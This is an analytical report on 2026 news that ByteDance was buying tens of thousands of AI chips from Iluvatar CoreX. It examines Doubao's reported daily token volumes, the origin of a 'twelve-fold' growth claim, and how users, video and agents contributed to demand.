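# Doubao's inference demand and ByteDance's chip purchases in 2026

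## What did the June 2026 reports say?

In June 2026, several news outlets reported that ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, was negotiating to buy, or had already bought, tens of thousands of AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a small chip designer in Shanghai. ByteDance needs a very large number of these chips to run Doubao, its AI chatbot, which has hundreds of millions of users. The choice of a little-known domestic supplier was newsworthy because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Some commentators also took the talks as a sign of how fast demand for Doubao was growing.

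### The companies and the terms

Doubao is the name of both ByteDance's consumer chatbot app and the family of AI models behind it. The app had 368 million monthly active users in May 2026, according to *5万GPU芯片大采购背后* (巨潮WAVE, 2026), a Chinese business commentary on the chip order. The models also serve other ByteDance products and outside customers, who pay by the token for access through Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud unit. A token is the unit in which a model processes and produces text, images or video; in text it is usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Demand for Doubao can therefore rise without new app users if businesses send the models more work or if each request takes more tokens to answer.

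Such models need computing power for training and for inference. Training uses large amounts of data to compute a model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds. The first and largest stage of training is called pre-training. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as the product is online, and its volume rises and falls with use, so a popular chatbot needs hardware continuously. Both training and inference run on AI chips, which are processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks. Many of these chips are called GPUs, or graphics processing units, because engineers first designed them for computer graphics.

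Iluvatar CoreX is much smaller than ByteDance, its prospective customer. It dates from December 2015 and joined the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The listing raised about HK$3.7 billion (US$476 million), according to *Kirkland Advises Iluvatar CoreX on its Hong Kong IPO* (2026), a notice from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised the underwriters. Iluvatar sells the Tiangai series of chips for training and the Zhikai series for inference. The other possible seller is Kunlunxin, the AI chip business of search company Baidu, whose chips are also called Kunlunxin.

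### The report of 15 June

The first report, Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026), appeared on 15 June. It cites two people familiar with the matter, who withheld their names because the talks were not public. They said ByteDance was in talks to buy AI chips from Iluvatar, and they expected Iluvatar to ship it at least 50,000 by the end of the year. Most would be used for inference as ByteDance expanded Doubao's customer base. The terms of the deal could still change, but an agreement would make Iluvatar ByteDance's third major domestic GPU supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon. Both sources said ByteDance was also considering Kunlunxin chips, and one said Tencent was already a Kunlunxin customer. ByteDance, Iluvatar, Baidu and Tencent did not respond to requests for comment.

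An order of this size would be a different kind of business for Iluvatar, which had until then mainly supplied government procurement projects, according to one of Reuters' sources. Reuters put the company's 2025 revenue at 1 billion yuan, about $148 million. Fifty thousand chips is also more than the 45,000 that Iluvatar shipped to all its customers in 2025, according to a count by the market research firm IDC, cited by 巨潮WAVE. Iluvatar's shares rose 12% in Hong Kong after the report. *天数智芯拉升，据报字节跳动正与其洽谈购买人工智能推理芯片事宜* (2026), a market note from 格隆汇 that morning, reported that Baidu's shares turned upward too.

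The status of the 50,000 chips is unclear even within this first account. Reuters reported that the parties might still agree on a deal, but also that its sources expected shipments within about six months. The Next Web's *ByteDance is in talks to buy AI chips from China's Iluvatar CoreX* (2026), which drew on the Reuters report the same day, treated the number as an expectation for the year, not backed by a signed commitment. That is the safest reading of the Reuters article. Still, a supplier can hardly deliver 50,000 chips by December unless negotiations are well advanced in June or some of the chips are already on their way.

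The Reuters report gives the reason for the purchase in one clause, about Doubao's customer base. Subsequent coverage gave that reason more emphasis. The next day, DIGITIMES's *ByteDance in talks for Iluvatar, Baidu Kunlunxin AI chips* presented the talks in the context of rising inference demand from the chatbot. 巨潮WAVE attributed to Reuters the claim that ByteDance was buying chiefly to handle Doubao's enormous computing load, which is stronger than anything Reuters wrote. Other commentators tied the talks to a twelve-fold rise in demand for Doubao, a figure that does not appear in the Reuters report.

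### Two more accounts on 18 June

Three days later, the Chinese financial news service Yicai published its own report, *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say*. Citing unnamed industry sources, Lv and Chen (2026) reported talks on 50,000 chips from the Zhikai series, for inference on large language models, and the Tiangai series, for training. If ByteDance was negotiating for both series, it also wanted some training capacity from Iluvatar, and Doubao's inference load would explain a little less of the purchase.

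The Tiangai detail may come from a loose translation. SMM's *ByteDance ramps up procurement of domestic chips* (2026), another English account from the same day, identifies the chips under negotiation as mainly the Zhikai series and then adds that the Tiangai series is for training. 钛媒体's *国产 AI 算力革命，走向「让子弹飞」时刻*, a Chinese commentary of 3 July, has almost the same sentence. Worded that way, the remark could simply be background on what Iluvatar sells. Lv and Chen also omit the words "at least" before the 50,000, which Yicai's Chinese report included, judging by the summary in 东方财富网's *字节跳动加量采购国产芯片 国产算力有望迈入供需两旺格局* (2026), so the English text is probably a loose translation in more than one place. The Reuters sources said "most" of the chips would go to inference, which leaves open what the rest would do. But the only evidence that some are for training is one ambiguous sentence, and every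 version is consistent with a purchase made up almost wholly of inference chips.

The conflict with the South China Morning Post is harder to explain away. Liu (2026) reported there, also on 18 June, that ByteDance had "quietly bought" tens of thousands of AI processors from Iluvatar at a favourable price. Liu cited two sources familiar with the matter, who said ByteDance was also discussing possible orders with a few other domestic chipmakers. Analysts placed Iluvatar, Biren Technology, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame in the second tier of Chinese suppliers, below Huawei and Cambricon. ByteDance and Iluvatar did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

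The reports of talks and of a completed purchase could both be true. ByteDance may have bought a first batch and kept negotiating for more, which would also explain why the Reuters sources expected so many chips to arrive within the year. The parties may also have signed a deal in the three days between the two articles. Or one pair of sources may have been wrong, perhaps because people on one side called the negotiation finished while the other side considered it open. A staged purchase seems most likely because it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, but no outlet reported one. The quantities don't help much either, because "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 chips or the full 50,000.

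All of this reporting relies on unnamed sources. Reuters and Liu each cite two, while Lv and Chen don't say how many they had. The outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement that Iluvatar was the seller and that the quantity was in the tens of thousands is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Yicai's report closely matches the one from three days earlier, including its description of Iluvatar as the third supplier after Huawei and Cambricon, and its sources may have added little beyond the names of the chips.

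The claims then became more definite as others repeated them. On 25 June, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker Iluvatar* (Chen, 2026) still described a "reported plan". The same day, 巨潮WAVE wrote that ByteDance itself had released a plan to buy at least 50,000 chips. The article cites no such announcement, and it later discusses what would follow if the deal were concluded. It also treats the jump in Iluvatar's share price as apparent confirmation, but investors had bought the shares because of the news, so the price is not independent evidence.

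### Confirmations and denials since June

Only the Kunlunxin part of the story has been denied, and that denial is anonymous too. On 29 June, new reports of a planned Hong Kong listing for Kunlunxin repeated that ByteDance was considering its chips. 第一财经's *字节跳动考虑合作百度昆仑芯* (2026) cites a person close to the matter as saying that ByteDance had no intention at present of working with Kunlunxin. A person close to ByteDance told the China Securities Journal the same thing, in a report carried by 东方财富网's *接近字节跳动人士回应市场传闻* (2026). By 3 July, 钛媒体 was describing this as a denial from ByteDance's side.

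The wording is narrower than that, because a lack of intention "at present" doesn't rule out that ByteDance looked at the chips two weeks earlier or that it will buy them later. Baidu has not clarified the matter. *百度否认昆仑芯IPO推迟市场传闻* (毛, 2026) reported that on 3 November Baidu denied a rumour that Kunlunxin's listing would be late and added that Kunlunxin was at the confidential stage of its application, when the rules forbid it to disclose material non-public information. A new customer the size of ByteDance could well count as such information, so Baidu's silence is weak evidence either way.

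Neither ByteDance nor Iluvatar appears to have publicly confirmed or denied a deal by early December 2026. On 10 July, soon after the reports, Iluvatar announced a sale of new shares that raised about HK$7.07 billion, nearly twice the proceeds of its January listing, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Iluvatar CoreX on its HK$7.07 Billion H-Share Placing* (2026). News of a large customer helps a company that is about to sell shares, and it is unclear whether any of the unnamed sources were connected to Iluvatar. Iluvatar CoreX's *Positive Profit Alert* (2026), published on 13 August, does not mention ByteDance. The company attributed its first-half profit mainly to gains on shares it held in another firm.

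The half-year results of 28 August are more informative, although management's review of the business names no customers. Iluvatar CoreX reported revenue of 654.2 million yuan from its inference chips in the six months to 30 June, up from 87.0 million a year earlier. It attributed the increase to a surge in demand for inference and strong sales of an advanced version of the Zhikai, and it listed the internet industry first among the sectors where customers had deployed the series. This revenue would correspond to about 54,500 chips at 12,000 yuan each, the average price that Reuters quoted from the broker Huatai Securities. The number was probably lower, because the company says its selling prices rose. Even so, Iluvatar could have delivered tens of thousands of chips to one large customer by the end of June, as Liu's sources claimed.

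Other figures in the same accounts fit better with deliveries later in the year. The gross margin on inference chips rose from 32.4% to 35.6%, which would be surprising after a big sale at a favourable price, unless ByteDance was buying the newer, more expensive version. Inventories nearly tripled in six months, from 710 million to 1,968 million yuan, as they might if the company were preparing a large shipment. Iluvatar CoreX books revenue when it hands over the goods, so an order signed in June and shipped in the autumn would not count in first-half sales.

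## Where does the twelve-fold figure come from?

The claim that demand for Doubao had risen twelve-fold appeared on 15 June 2026, the same day as the first report of the chip talks. The website Startup Fortune divided 50 trillion tokens a day by 4 trillion, called the result a twelve-fold increase "in roughly eighteen months" and credited Reuters for the inputs. The arithmetic is correct, but the period is wrong and the credit to Reuters is doubtful. The 50 trillion figure was also already six months old, so the article greatly understated how much Doubao's volume had grown.

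### The origin of the two numbers

The Reuters report on Iluvatar contains no token figures. Rajan's *ByteDance to spend about $14 billion in Nvidia chips in 2026* (2025), a Reuters brief from 31 December 2025, has none either. It relays a South China Morning Post report that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026. Reuters said it could not immediately verify that report.

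The twelve-fold figure more likely comes from the South China Morning Post report. An account of it in American Bazaar puts Doubao at more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, up from 4 trillion in December 2024. Munene's *ByteDance Plans $14 Billion NVIDIA H200 Chip Purchase to Expand AI Capacity* gives the same figures and dates, and attributes the 50 trillion to Volcano Engine's leadership. Someone who knew the budget story through Reuters could easily have credited Reuters with everything in it. Another Reuters article with both numbers may exist, but it would not be independent evidence, because the numbers are Volcano Engine's own.

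The two figures are twelve months apart. Eighteen months is the time from December 2024 to mid-June 2026, when Startup Fortune published its article, so the writer probably mistook the December 2025 volume for the current one.

### Volcano Engine's announcements

ByteDance Seed's *8 Key Moments of Doubao Large Models in 2024* (2024), a page from the company's AI research team dated 30 December 2024, gives the lower number, an average daily usage of more than 4 trillion tokens, which was 33 times the level at the models' release in May. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, announced the release figure of 120 billion on 15 May 2024, according to Yicai Global (2024). Daily usage had passed 500 billion tokens by late July, according to *火山引擎AI创新巡展大会携手川渝企业探索AI转型新机遇* (万, 2024), a report from a Volcano Engine event in Chengdu.

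*Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (KrASIA, 2025) reports daily usage of 12.7 trillion tokens in March 2025 and more than 30 trillion in September. Volcano Engine's figure for May was 16.4 trillion. The May and September figures are consistent with the statement in *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿* (datayuan, 2025) that volume rose more than 80% from the end of May to the end of September. TechNode (2025) reported more than 50 trillion in December.

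On 2 April 2026, Volcano Engine announced that Doubao had reached 120 trillion daily tokens (Cheng, 2026, *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*). TechNode dates that volume to March. On 23 June, Tan announced more than 180 trillion (证券时报 [Securities Times], 2026, *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布*).

| Month | Tokens a day (trillions) | Multiple of the previous figure | Doubling time (months) |
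|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0.12 | – | – |
| July 2024 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| December 2024 | 4 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| March 2025 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| May 2025 | 16.4 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| September 2025 | 30 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| December 2025 | 50 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| March 2026 | 120 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| June 2026 | 180 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The doubling time is how many months volume would take to double at its average growth rate since the previous figure. It equals the months elapsed divided by the base-2 logarithm of the multiple. Most of the volumes are thresholds that Volcano Engine said it had passed, so the true values were somewhat higher and the doubling times are approximate.

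From December 2024 to June 2026, the eighteen months Startup Fortune was describing, volume rose 45-fold, doubling every 3.3 months. That is the same pace as in the year of the twelve-fold rise. A twelve-fold rise over eighteen months would have meant doubling only every 4.9 months. Startup Fortune could not have known the June figure, which came out eight days later, but the 120 trillion figure had been public since April and already implied a thirty-fold rise in fifteen months.

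"Twelve-fold" is nearly right for one recent period, May 2025 to June 2026, when volume rose from 16.4 to 180 trillion, or about 11-fold in thirteen months. Tan described the past year's growth as more than tenfold, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). The claim in June that Doubao's use had grown roughly twelve-fold in a year therefore gave a fair idea of the growth rate, although it was calculated from older numbers.

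### Did growth slow in the spring of 2026?

Growth had slowed in percentage terms by June, although Tan also said that month that it showed no sign of slowing. Volume rose by half between March and June, after more than doubling between December and March according to the table. The table exaggerates the contrast a little, because December's "more than 50 trillion" was a minimum. Cheng reported Volcano Engine's own comparison, that volume doubled in the three months before the April announcement, which implies about 60 trillion around the turn of the year. Even so, another doubling would have brought the June figure to 240 trillion, and rounding can't plausibly explain the gap between that and the reported 180 trillion.

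Tan was right in absolute terms. Daily volume rose by about 60 trillion tokens in each of the first two quarters of 2026. A company that already has the hardware for its present traffic buys chips for the traffic it expects to add, so the absolute increase is a better guide to its purchases than the percentage. The twelve-fold rise in 2025 added 46 trillion tokens a day over the whole year, less than Doubao added between March and June 2026.

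One slower quarter is also weak evidence of a lasting change. The spring's doubling time of about five months is close to the four to five and a half months seen from March to December 2025. The winter's faster growth looks like the exception, and Volcano Engine attributed it to AI video and AI agents (programs that carry out a task through many successive calls to a model). A chip shortage could also have caused the slowdown, because the series counts only tokens the models processed, not requests ByteDance turned away or customers it could not take on.

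### What the count covers

The announced token counts cover the whole family of Doubao models, although some reports, including American Bazaar's, attribute them to the chatbot alone. Volcano Engine's headline figure combines tokens from the app, outside customers and ByteDance's other products.

A market estimate in 证券时报 puts all calls to large models on China's public clouds in 2025 at 1,944 trillion tokens and Volcano Engine's share at 49.5%, or about 962 trillion. The company's own announcements imply a far larger total for Doubao, more than 6,000 trillion tokens in 2025 even if volume stayed flat from each announcement to the next. Volcano Engine's public-cloud figure is less than a sixth of that, probably because it covers paying outside customers and omits the Doubao app and the rest of ByteDance's own use, though the two counts may differ in other ways too.

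The scope of the series may also have widened. In May 2024, Tan gave the 120 billion tokens alongside a separate count of 30 million generated images a day. In December 2024, *火山引擎FORCE总结及API收入预期*, an analyst's report from Guosen Securities (熊, 2024), attributed the 4 trillion to Doubao's "general model", its main language model, and described the image, music and video models separately. ByteDance Seed's page from the same month attributes the 4 trillion to the Doubao models as a group. The later announcements also give figures for the whole group, and Volcano Engine now names video among the main causes of growth. If the 4 trillion covered one model and the 50 trillion covered all of them, part of the twelve-fold rise came from counting more models. The size of that part depends mostly on how many tokens a video takes.

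The announcements also don't specify whether the daily total includes cached tokens. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse intermediate results stored in a cache. Volcano Engine bills these cached tokens separately from new input and output, so it evidently meters all three, but the announcements don't give the split. This matters most for agents, which resend much of the same text at every step. If the total includes every repetition, a single long task can add many tokens but little new text.

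No outside auditor appears to have checked any of these figures. Volcano Engine sells tokens, presents the totals at its own product launches and has an interest in large ones. The announced figures are consistent with each other. The 33-fold rise of 2024, the 80% rise over the summer of 2025 and the more than tenfold rise to June 2026 all match the volumes in the table. LatePost, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in late March 2026 that daily volume had passed 100 trillion tokens after rising more than 60% in under two months, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). That fits the 120 trillion announced a week later. But LatePost's information may well have come from inside the company, and even consistent totals can be inflated by a generous definition of usage.

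News reports have defined a related figure, the number of companies using over a trillion tokens, in different ways. In April, Cheng reported that 140 companies had used more than a trillion tokens cumulatively, up from 100 at the end of 2025. In June, 证券时报 reported that more than 200 companies were using over a trillion tokens a year, and compared this annual figure with the same cumulative figure of 100. It is unclear whether Volcano Engine or the journalists changed the wording.

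### Comparison with the national totals

Official Chinese statistics offer an outside check on the company's numbers, but they also raise problems. The National Data Administration, China's main data regulator, disclosed on 24 March 2026 that the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, as Fortune (2026) also reported. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, reported this total alongside Doubao's 120 trillion for the same month. Five months later, TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gave a national total of more than 500 trillion a day as of June.

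If these numbers are right, Doubao's share of China's tokens fell from about 86% in March to 36% in June, even though its own volume rose by half. All other models in China combined would have grown from 20 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion, a sixteen-fold increase in three months. Rivals such as Alibaba and Tencent were certainly growing. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model drew 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, according to the same TechNode article. But it is much easier for a new model to grow that fast from a small base than for the rest of a national market to do so.

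A difference in counting is the more likely explanation. The regulator published its March total a week before the month ended, and may have based it on data from earlier in the year, when volumes were lower everywhere. Using LatePost's 100 trillion instead of 120 trillion would lower Doubao's March share to 71%. The regulator may also have left out some of the traffic inside companies' own products. In that case, the 140 trillion doesn't include all of the 120 trillion, and dividing one by the other doesn't give a market share. There is a smaller mismatch in ByteDance's figure, because some of its tokens come from its growing overseas business, according to LatePost, and presumably don't belong in a Chinese total.

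The origin of the June total is less clear. TechNode took it from the Chinese site IT Home and describes it as a measure of "aggregate model processing activity", but doesn't name the agency that compiled it. Wei Liang, deputy head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, was still citing the March total on 18 July in a preview for a state television programme, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). The 500 trillion may therefore come from a different survey with a wider scope. Until someone publishes the two methods, the national totals can't show whether Doubao lost ground to its rivals in the spring. They are compatible with Volcano Engine's figures only in that neither total is smaller than Doubao's volume.

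### Tokens and computing work

Even an accurate token count would be an imperfect guide to how many chips ByteDance needs, because some tokens take much more computation than others. Volcano Engine's prices reflect this. For Doubao 2.1 Pro, the flagship model it released in June 2026, 证券时报 lists 6 yuan per million input tokens, 30 yuan per million output tokens and 1.2 yuan per million cached input tokens.

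An agent that sends 9,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new ones and receives a 500-token answer adds 10,500 tokens to the daily total. So does a user who sends a 500-token question and receives a 10,000-token report. At the listed prices, the agent's request costs about 0.03 yuan and the user's about 0.30, nearly ten times as much. Prices also include a margin and reflect competition, so the difference in computing work may not be tenfold, but it is probably large.

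The number of tokens a task takes can also change. In October 2025, Volcano Engine introduced a setting that limits how long its Doubao 1.6 model reasons before it answers. On the low setting, the model produced 77.5% fewer output tokens with results as good as before, according to the company's figures in datayuan. If many customers chose that setting, the token count would fall even though they got the same work done. Longer reasoning can raise the count without any new users.

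The size of the model matters too. In December 2024, 熊 estimated how many chips Doubao would need at 100 trillion tokens a day, a volume it reached fifteen months later. The calculation assumes two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses. 熊 guessed that Doubao used 110 billion parameters per token, allowed for peaks of three times the average load, and assumed that chips would run at 45% of their maximum speed. This gave about 858,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. For ten times as many tokens, 熊 multiplied the number of chips by ten.

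That last step is valid only if the average token always takes the same amount of computing work. With a model that used 20 billion parameters at a time, the same formula would give about 156,000 chips for 100 trillion tokens. Volcano Engine sells larger and smaller models, including a "lite" version of Doubao 1.6, and its customers can switch between them. The twelve-fold rise in tokens required less than twelve times the computing work if customers moved towards smaller models during 2025, and more if they moved towards larger ones.

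## What drove the growth in Doubao's use?

Daily users of the Doubao app roughly doubled between December 2025 and mid-2026, while the daily token volume of the Doubao models grew 3.6-fold, from 50 trillion to 180 trillion. New users therefore explain only part of the growth, and probably a small part, because an ordinary conversation uses few tokens. Volcano Engine's Tan Dai named AI video and AI agents as the main causes. Agents could plausibly account for an increase of this size. Video seems to have added much more to computing work than to token volume.

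### More users

Doubao passed 100 million daily active users in December 2025, according to TechNode, which cited people familiar with ByteDance's internal data. The number exceeded 200 million in the first half of 2026, according to a LatePost report summarised in *字節跳動丨豆包傳每日收入不足百萬 重心轉企業服務* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) gives 382 million monthly users for the same half-year, so more than half of Doubao's monthly users open it on a typical day.

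ByteDance's other apps brought in many of these people. TechNode credits free exposure on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and on the news app Toutiao. KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* quotes an insider who said that ByteDance had spent less on promoting Doubao than on any other product that reached 100 million daily users. Image and video features also attracted users. One photo tool, which makes a three-frame collage, brought millions of downloads a day.

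The second 100 million came with a more visible campaign. On 16 February 2026, Doubao provided interactive features for the Spring Festival Gala, the state television show on the eve of the Lunar New Year, and began giving users holiday cash gifts. The app logged 1.9 billion interactions during the broadcast, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). If each used 2,000 tokens, the total would have been 3.8 trillion, a few per cent of one day's volume at the time. The gala could therefore have raised later totals only through users who kept using the app, and how many did so is unknown.

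Doubling the users would have raised the daily volume from 50 trillion to 100 trillion tokens if every token came from the app and each user's consumption had stayed the same. The other 80 trillion would need a different explanation. This calculation overstates the new users' contribution, because the app can't account for every token. If it did, 200 million users would each average 900,000 tokens a day, and nobody gets through that much text in the 15 to 20 minutes that LatePost says an average user spends in the app.

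If a user asks ten questions of 100 tokens each and gets answers of 500 tokens, the conversation contains 6,000 tokens of text. The model also processes the earlier part of the conversation again with every new question, so the total is about 33,000 tokens if nothing shortens the history. If 200 million people each had one such conversation a day, they would use 6.6 trillion tokens a day, less than 4% of the June total. The 100 million users who joined after December would account for 3.3 trillion of the 130 trillion that Doubao gained.

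Besides chatting by text, Doubao's users send photos, talk to the app and ask for answers that take long reasoning. LatePost put the computing cost of a day's text chat at a few fen (hundredths of a yuan) per person, but estimated that the whole app costs tens of millions of yuan a day, or at least 10 fen for each of 200 million users. Most of the app's computing load therefore probably comes from its heavier functions, which LatePost said cost several times to dozens of times as much as text.

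Reasoning also raises the number of tokens per request for business customers. In October 2025, Volcano Engine said that its deep-thinking mode improved results by 31% on average, but that customers used it for only 18% of their work because it was slower and more expensive, according to datayuan. Even at 18%, the mode would produce about half of all output tokens if its answers were five times as long as those without reasoning.

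### Video

Volcano Engine charges for video by the token, although a video contains no words to count. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*, a guide from a company that resells access to AI models, sets out the rule for Seedance, ByteDance's family of video models:

tokens = (seconds of input video + seconds of output video) × width × height × frames per second ÷ 1,024

The *Seedance 2.5* price page from Pika, an AI video company that works with ByteDance's overseas cloud brand, gives the same formula for clips made without an input video.

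Commentators often cite about 20,000 tokens for one second of video at 720p, a common high-definition format. The formula gives a similar figure of 21,600 tokens a second for a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 24 frames per second. CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) cites a slightly lower figure from Volcano Engine's website, about 308,880 tokens for 15 seconds, or 20,592 a second. A frame of 1,248 by 704 pixels gives exactly that result, so the model's 720p output is probably a little smaller than the standard format.

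A 15-second clip therefore takes about nine times as many tokens as the ten-question conversation. Editing an existing 15-second clip takes twice as many tokens as generating one, because the input clip also counts. The number also rises with resolution. If the same rule applies to the 4K version of Seedance 2.0 that Volcano Engine announced in June, a 15-second 4K clip takes about 2.9 million tokens.

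Yang Wei, a professor of management at the business school CEIBS, considers video the main driver of Doubao's growth. In *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, Yang (2026) argues that the traffic outsiders can trace is much too small to explain China's total, and that video on ByteDance's platforms accounts for the rest. The argument relies partly on the claim that a single AI video can take tens of millions of tokens. Under the billing rule, 10 million tokens correspond to about eight minutes of 720p video. Yang's figure could therefore be right for a finished episode, counting all its clips and discarded attempts, but it is far too high for the short clips that the model produces in one go.

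Sales figures also suggest that video makes up a small part of the token count. LatePost reported that Seedance was bringing in more than 1 billion yuan a month, mostly from businesses. CnTechPost lists prices of 46 yuan per million tokens for generating video and 28 yuan for editing it. At those prices, 1 billion yuan buys between 22 and 36 trillion tokens a month, or 0.7 to 1.2 trillion a day, which is less than 1% of Doubao's June volume. Discounts would raise the share, but paid video would reach 10% of the total only if customers paid about 2 yuan per million tokens.

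ByteDance's own apps also generate video, much of it free to the user. LatePost's figures imply that computing costs about 14 yuan per million video tokens, and a little over 1 billion yuan a month for the entire Doubao app. At those costs, the app could produce at most roughly 2.5 trillion tokens a day, even if it only made videos. The editing app Jianying and the image and video app Jimeng presumably add more, but they would have to generate an enormous amount of video to account for a large part of the 180 trillion tokens.

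The release dates also fit poorly with the idea that video generation drove the growth. Seedance 2.0 came out on 12 February, but in early March only ByteDance and a first group of invited companies could use it, according to CnTechPost. Volcano Engine opened it to business customers for public testing on 2 April, the day it announced 120 trillion daily tokens. Most outside customers therefore could not have used the new model during the winter, when Doubao's volume grew fastest. Seedance 2.5, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds, was still in internal testing when Tan announced 180 trillion daily tokens in June.

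Tan nevertheless put video first when explaining the growth in tokens, as Cheng reported in April. The daily total may count more tokens per video than the bills do, or Tan may have included the text work that goes into a video, such as writing scripts and planning scenes. Or Tan, who sells Seedance, may have stressed a product that matters greatly to the business. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) reports that ByteDance's large-model business was bringing in US$4 billion a year by July, and LatePost put Seedance at about US$2 billion. Video would then earn around half of the revenue from perhaps 1% of the tokens. The high price reflects heavy computation as well as a high margin, so video probably creates much more demand for chips than its share of the token count suggests.

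### Agents and coding

An agent uses many tokens because the model keeps no memory between calls. At each step, the agent must resend the instructions, the files and the record of what it has done so far. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of material, and at each step the model writes 300 tokens and gets back 1,000 tokens of results, all of which stay in the record. After 50 steps the model has processed about 2.1 million tokens, although only 74,000 of them were new. After 100 steps the total is about 7.5 million, because the record gets longer with each step.

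Doubao's use grew by 60 trillion tokens a day in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The table shows, for each kind of task, how many extra tasks would have produced that growth on their own.

| Task | Tokens per task | Extra tasks a day needed to add 60 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text conversation with ten questions | 33,000 | 1.8 billion |
| 15-second video at 720p | 308,880 | 194 million |
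| Agent task with 50 steps | 2.1 million | 28 million |
| Agent task with 100 steps | 7.5 million | 8 million |

The first row is unrealistic because China has too few people, and 194 million extra clips a day would mean nearly one for every Doubao user. Eight million long agent tasks is still a large number, but programs can start them without anyone typing a request. The comparison assumes that Volcano Engine's total includes cached tokens. If it doesn't, each agent task adds far less to the count.

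Most of the tokens in Doubao's coding and agent work are repeated input, judging by Volcano Engine's prices. The company puts the average price of Doubao 2.1 Pro for this work at 1.96 yuan per million tokens, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*, even though new input costs 6 yuan and output costs 30. The average can be that low only if between 84% and 97% of the tokens are cached input, which costs 1.2 yuan. Token growth from agents therefore overstates the growth in computing work, while token growth from video understates it.

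The timing fits agents better than video. Early in 2026, Chinese developers took up OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. Cheng reported that Volcano Engine worked with OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, to open a Chinese mirror of ClawHub, the project's online hub for developers. Volcano Engine also sells its own agent product, ArkClaw, which people can use from messaging services such as WeChat and DingTalk. In late March, LatePost attributed Volcano Engine's decision to raise its 2026 sales target for model access to the popularity of agents and to new models, according to CnTechPost. That supports one half of Tan's explanation, though LatePost may again have relied on the company.

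Agents have changed traffic this much on OpenRouter, a service developers use to call models from many companies. According to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Yang cites, programming rose from 11% of the service's usage in early 2024 to more than 50%, and automated agent workflows came to produce over half of all output tokens. The same shift at Doubao would be smaller because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers. ByteDance has published no comparable breakdown.

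Coding overlaps with agents because the programs that write software are usually agents. Tan did not mention coding separately in April, but by June 证券时报 listed AI coding alongside agents and video as a cause of the growth. 张 describes a demonstration in which Doubao 2.1 Pro worked on a chip design for nearly 18 hours and wrote 1,303 lines of code. If the model took one step a minute and processed an average record of 100,000 tokens at each step, such a run would use roughly 108 million tokens, about as many as 350 short video clips. In another demonstration, a single developer directed more than 500 agents at once to build a 3D city.

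These examples are better evidence about future demand than about the growth up to June, because Volcano Engine released Doubao 2.1 Pro on the day it announced the figure of 180 trillion tokens. Earlier coding use must have relied on older Doubao models. Some of that use was inside ByteDance, which was already using AI coding on a large scale to develop its own software, according to 证券时报's *Token调用量突破一百八十万亿 豆包大模型跨越“质变点”*.

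### Outside customers and ByteDance's own products

The reported number of companies above the trillion-token mark doubled in the first half of 2026, to more than 200. They include internet companies, manufacturers, banks and carmakers. The count shows that heavy use spread to more businesses, but it is a poor measure of volume. Two hundred companies each using exactly a trillion tokens a year would together use about 0.55 trillion a day, or 0.3% of the June total. The largest customers may use many times the one-trillion minimum.

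The same 证券时报 article reports that more than 1.1 million businesses and individuals use Volcano Engine's model service. Some put Doubao into products for the public. Doubao's models run on more than 700 million devices, including over seven million cars, and nine of the world's ten largest phone makers are Volcano Engine customers. People who use Doubao through these products aren't counted among the app's daily users, so consumer and business demand are hard to separate.

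Volcano Engine handled 962 trillion public-cloud tokens in 2025, or 2.6 trillion a day. That would be about 12% of Doubao's announced volume, which averaged roughly 22 trillion tokens a day that year if it rose steadily between announcements. IDC put Volcano Engine's share of the public-cloud market at 49.5%, almost the same as its estimate of 49.2% for the first half of 2025. The outside business therefore seems to have grown mainly because the market grew.

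ByteDance's own products may not account for all of the other 88%. IDC's public-cloud count probably omits those products, but it may also exclude overseas customers, video or cached tokens. If cached tokens made up 80% of what outside customers used and IDC ignored them, outside customers actually used about 13 trillion tokens a day, more than half of Doubao's daily average for the year.

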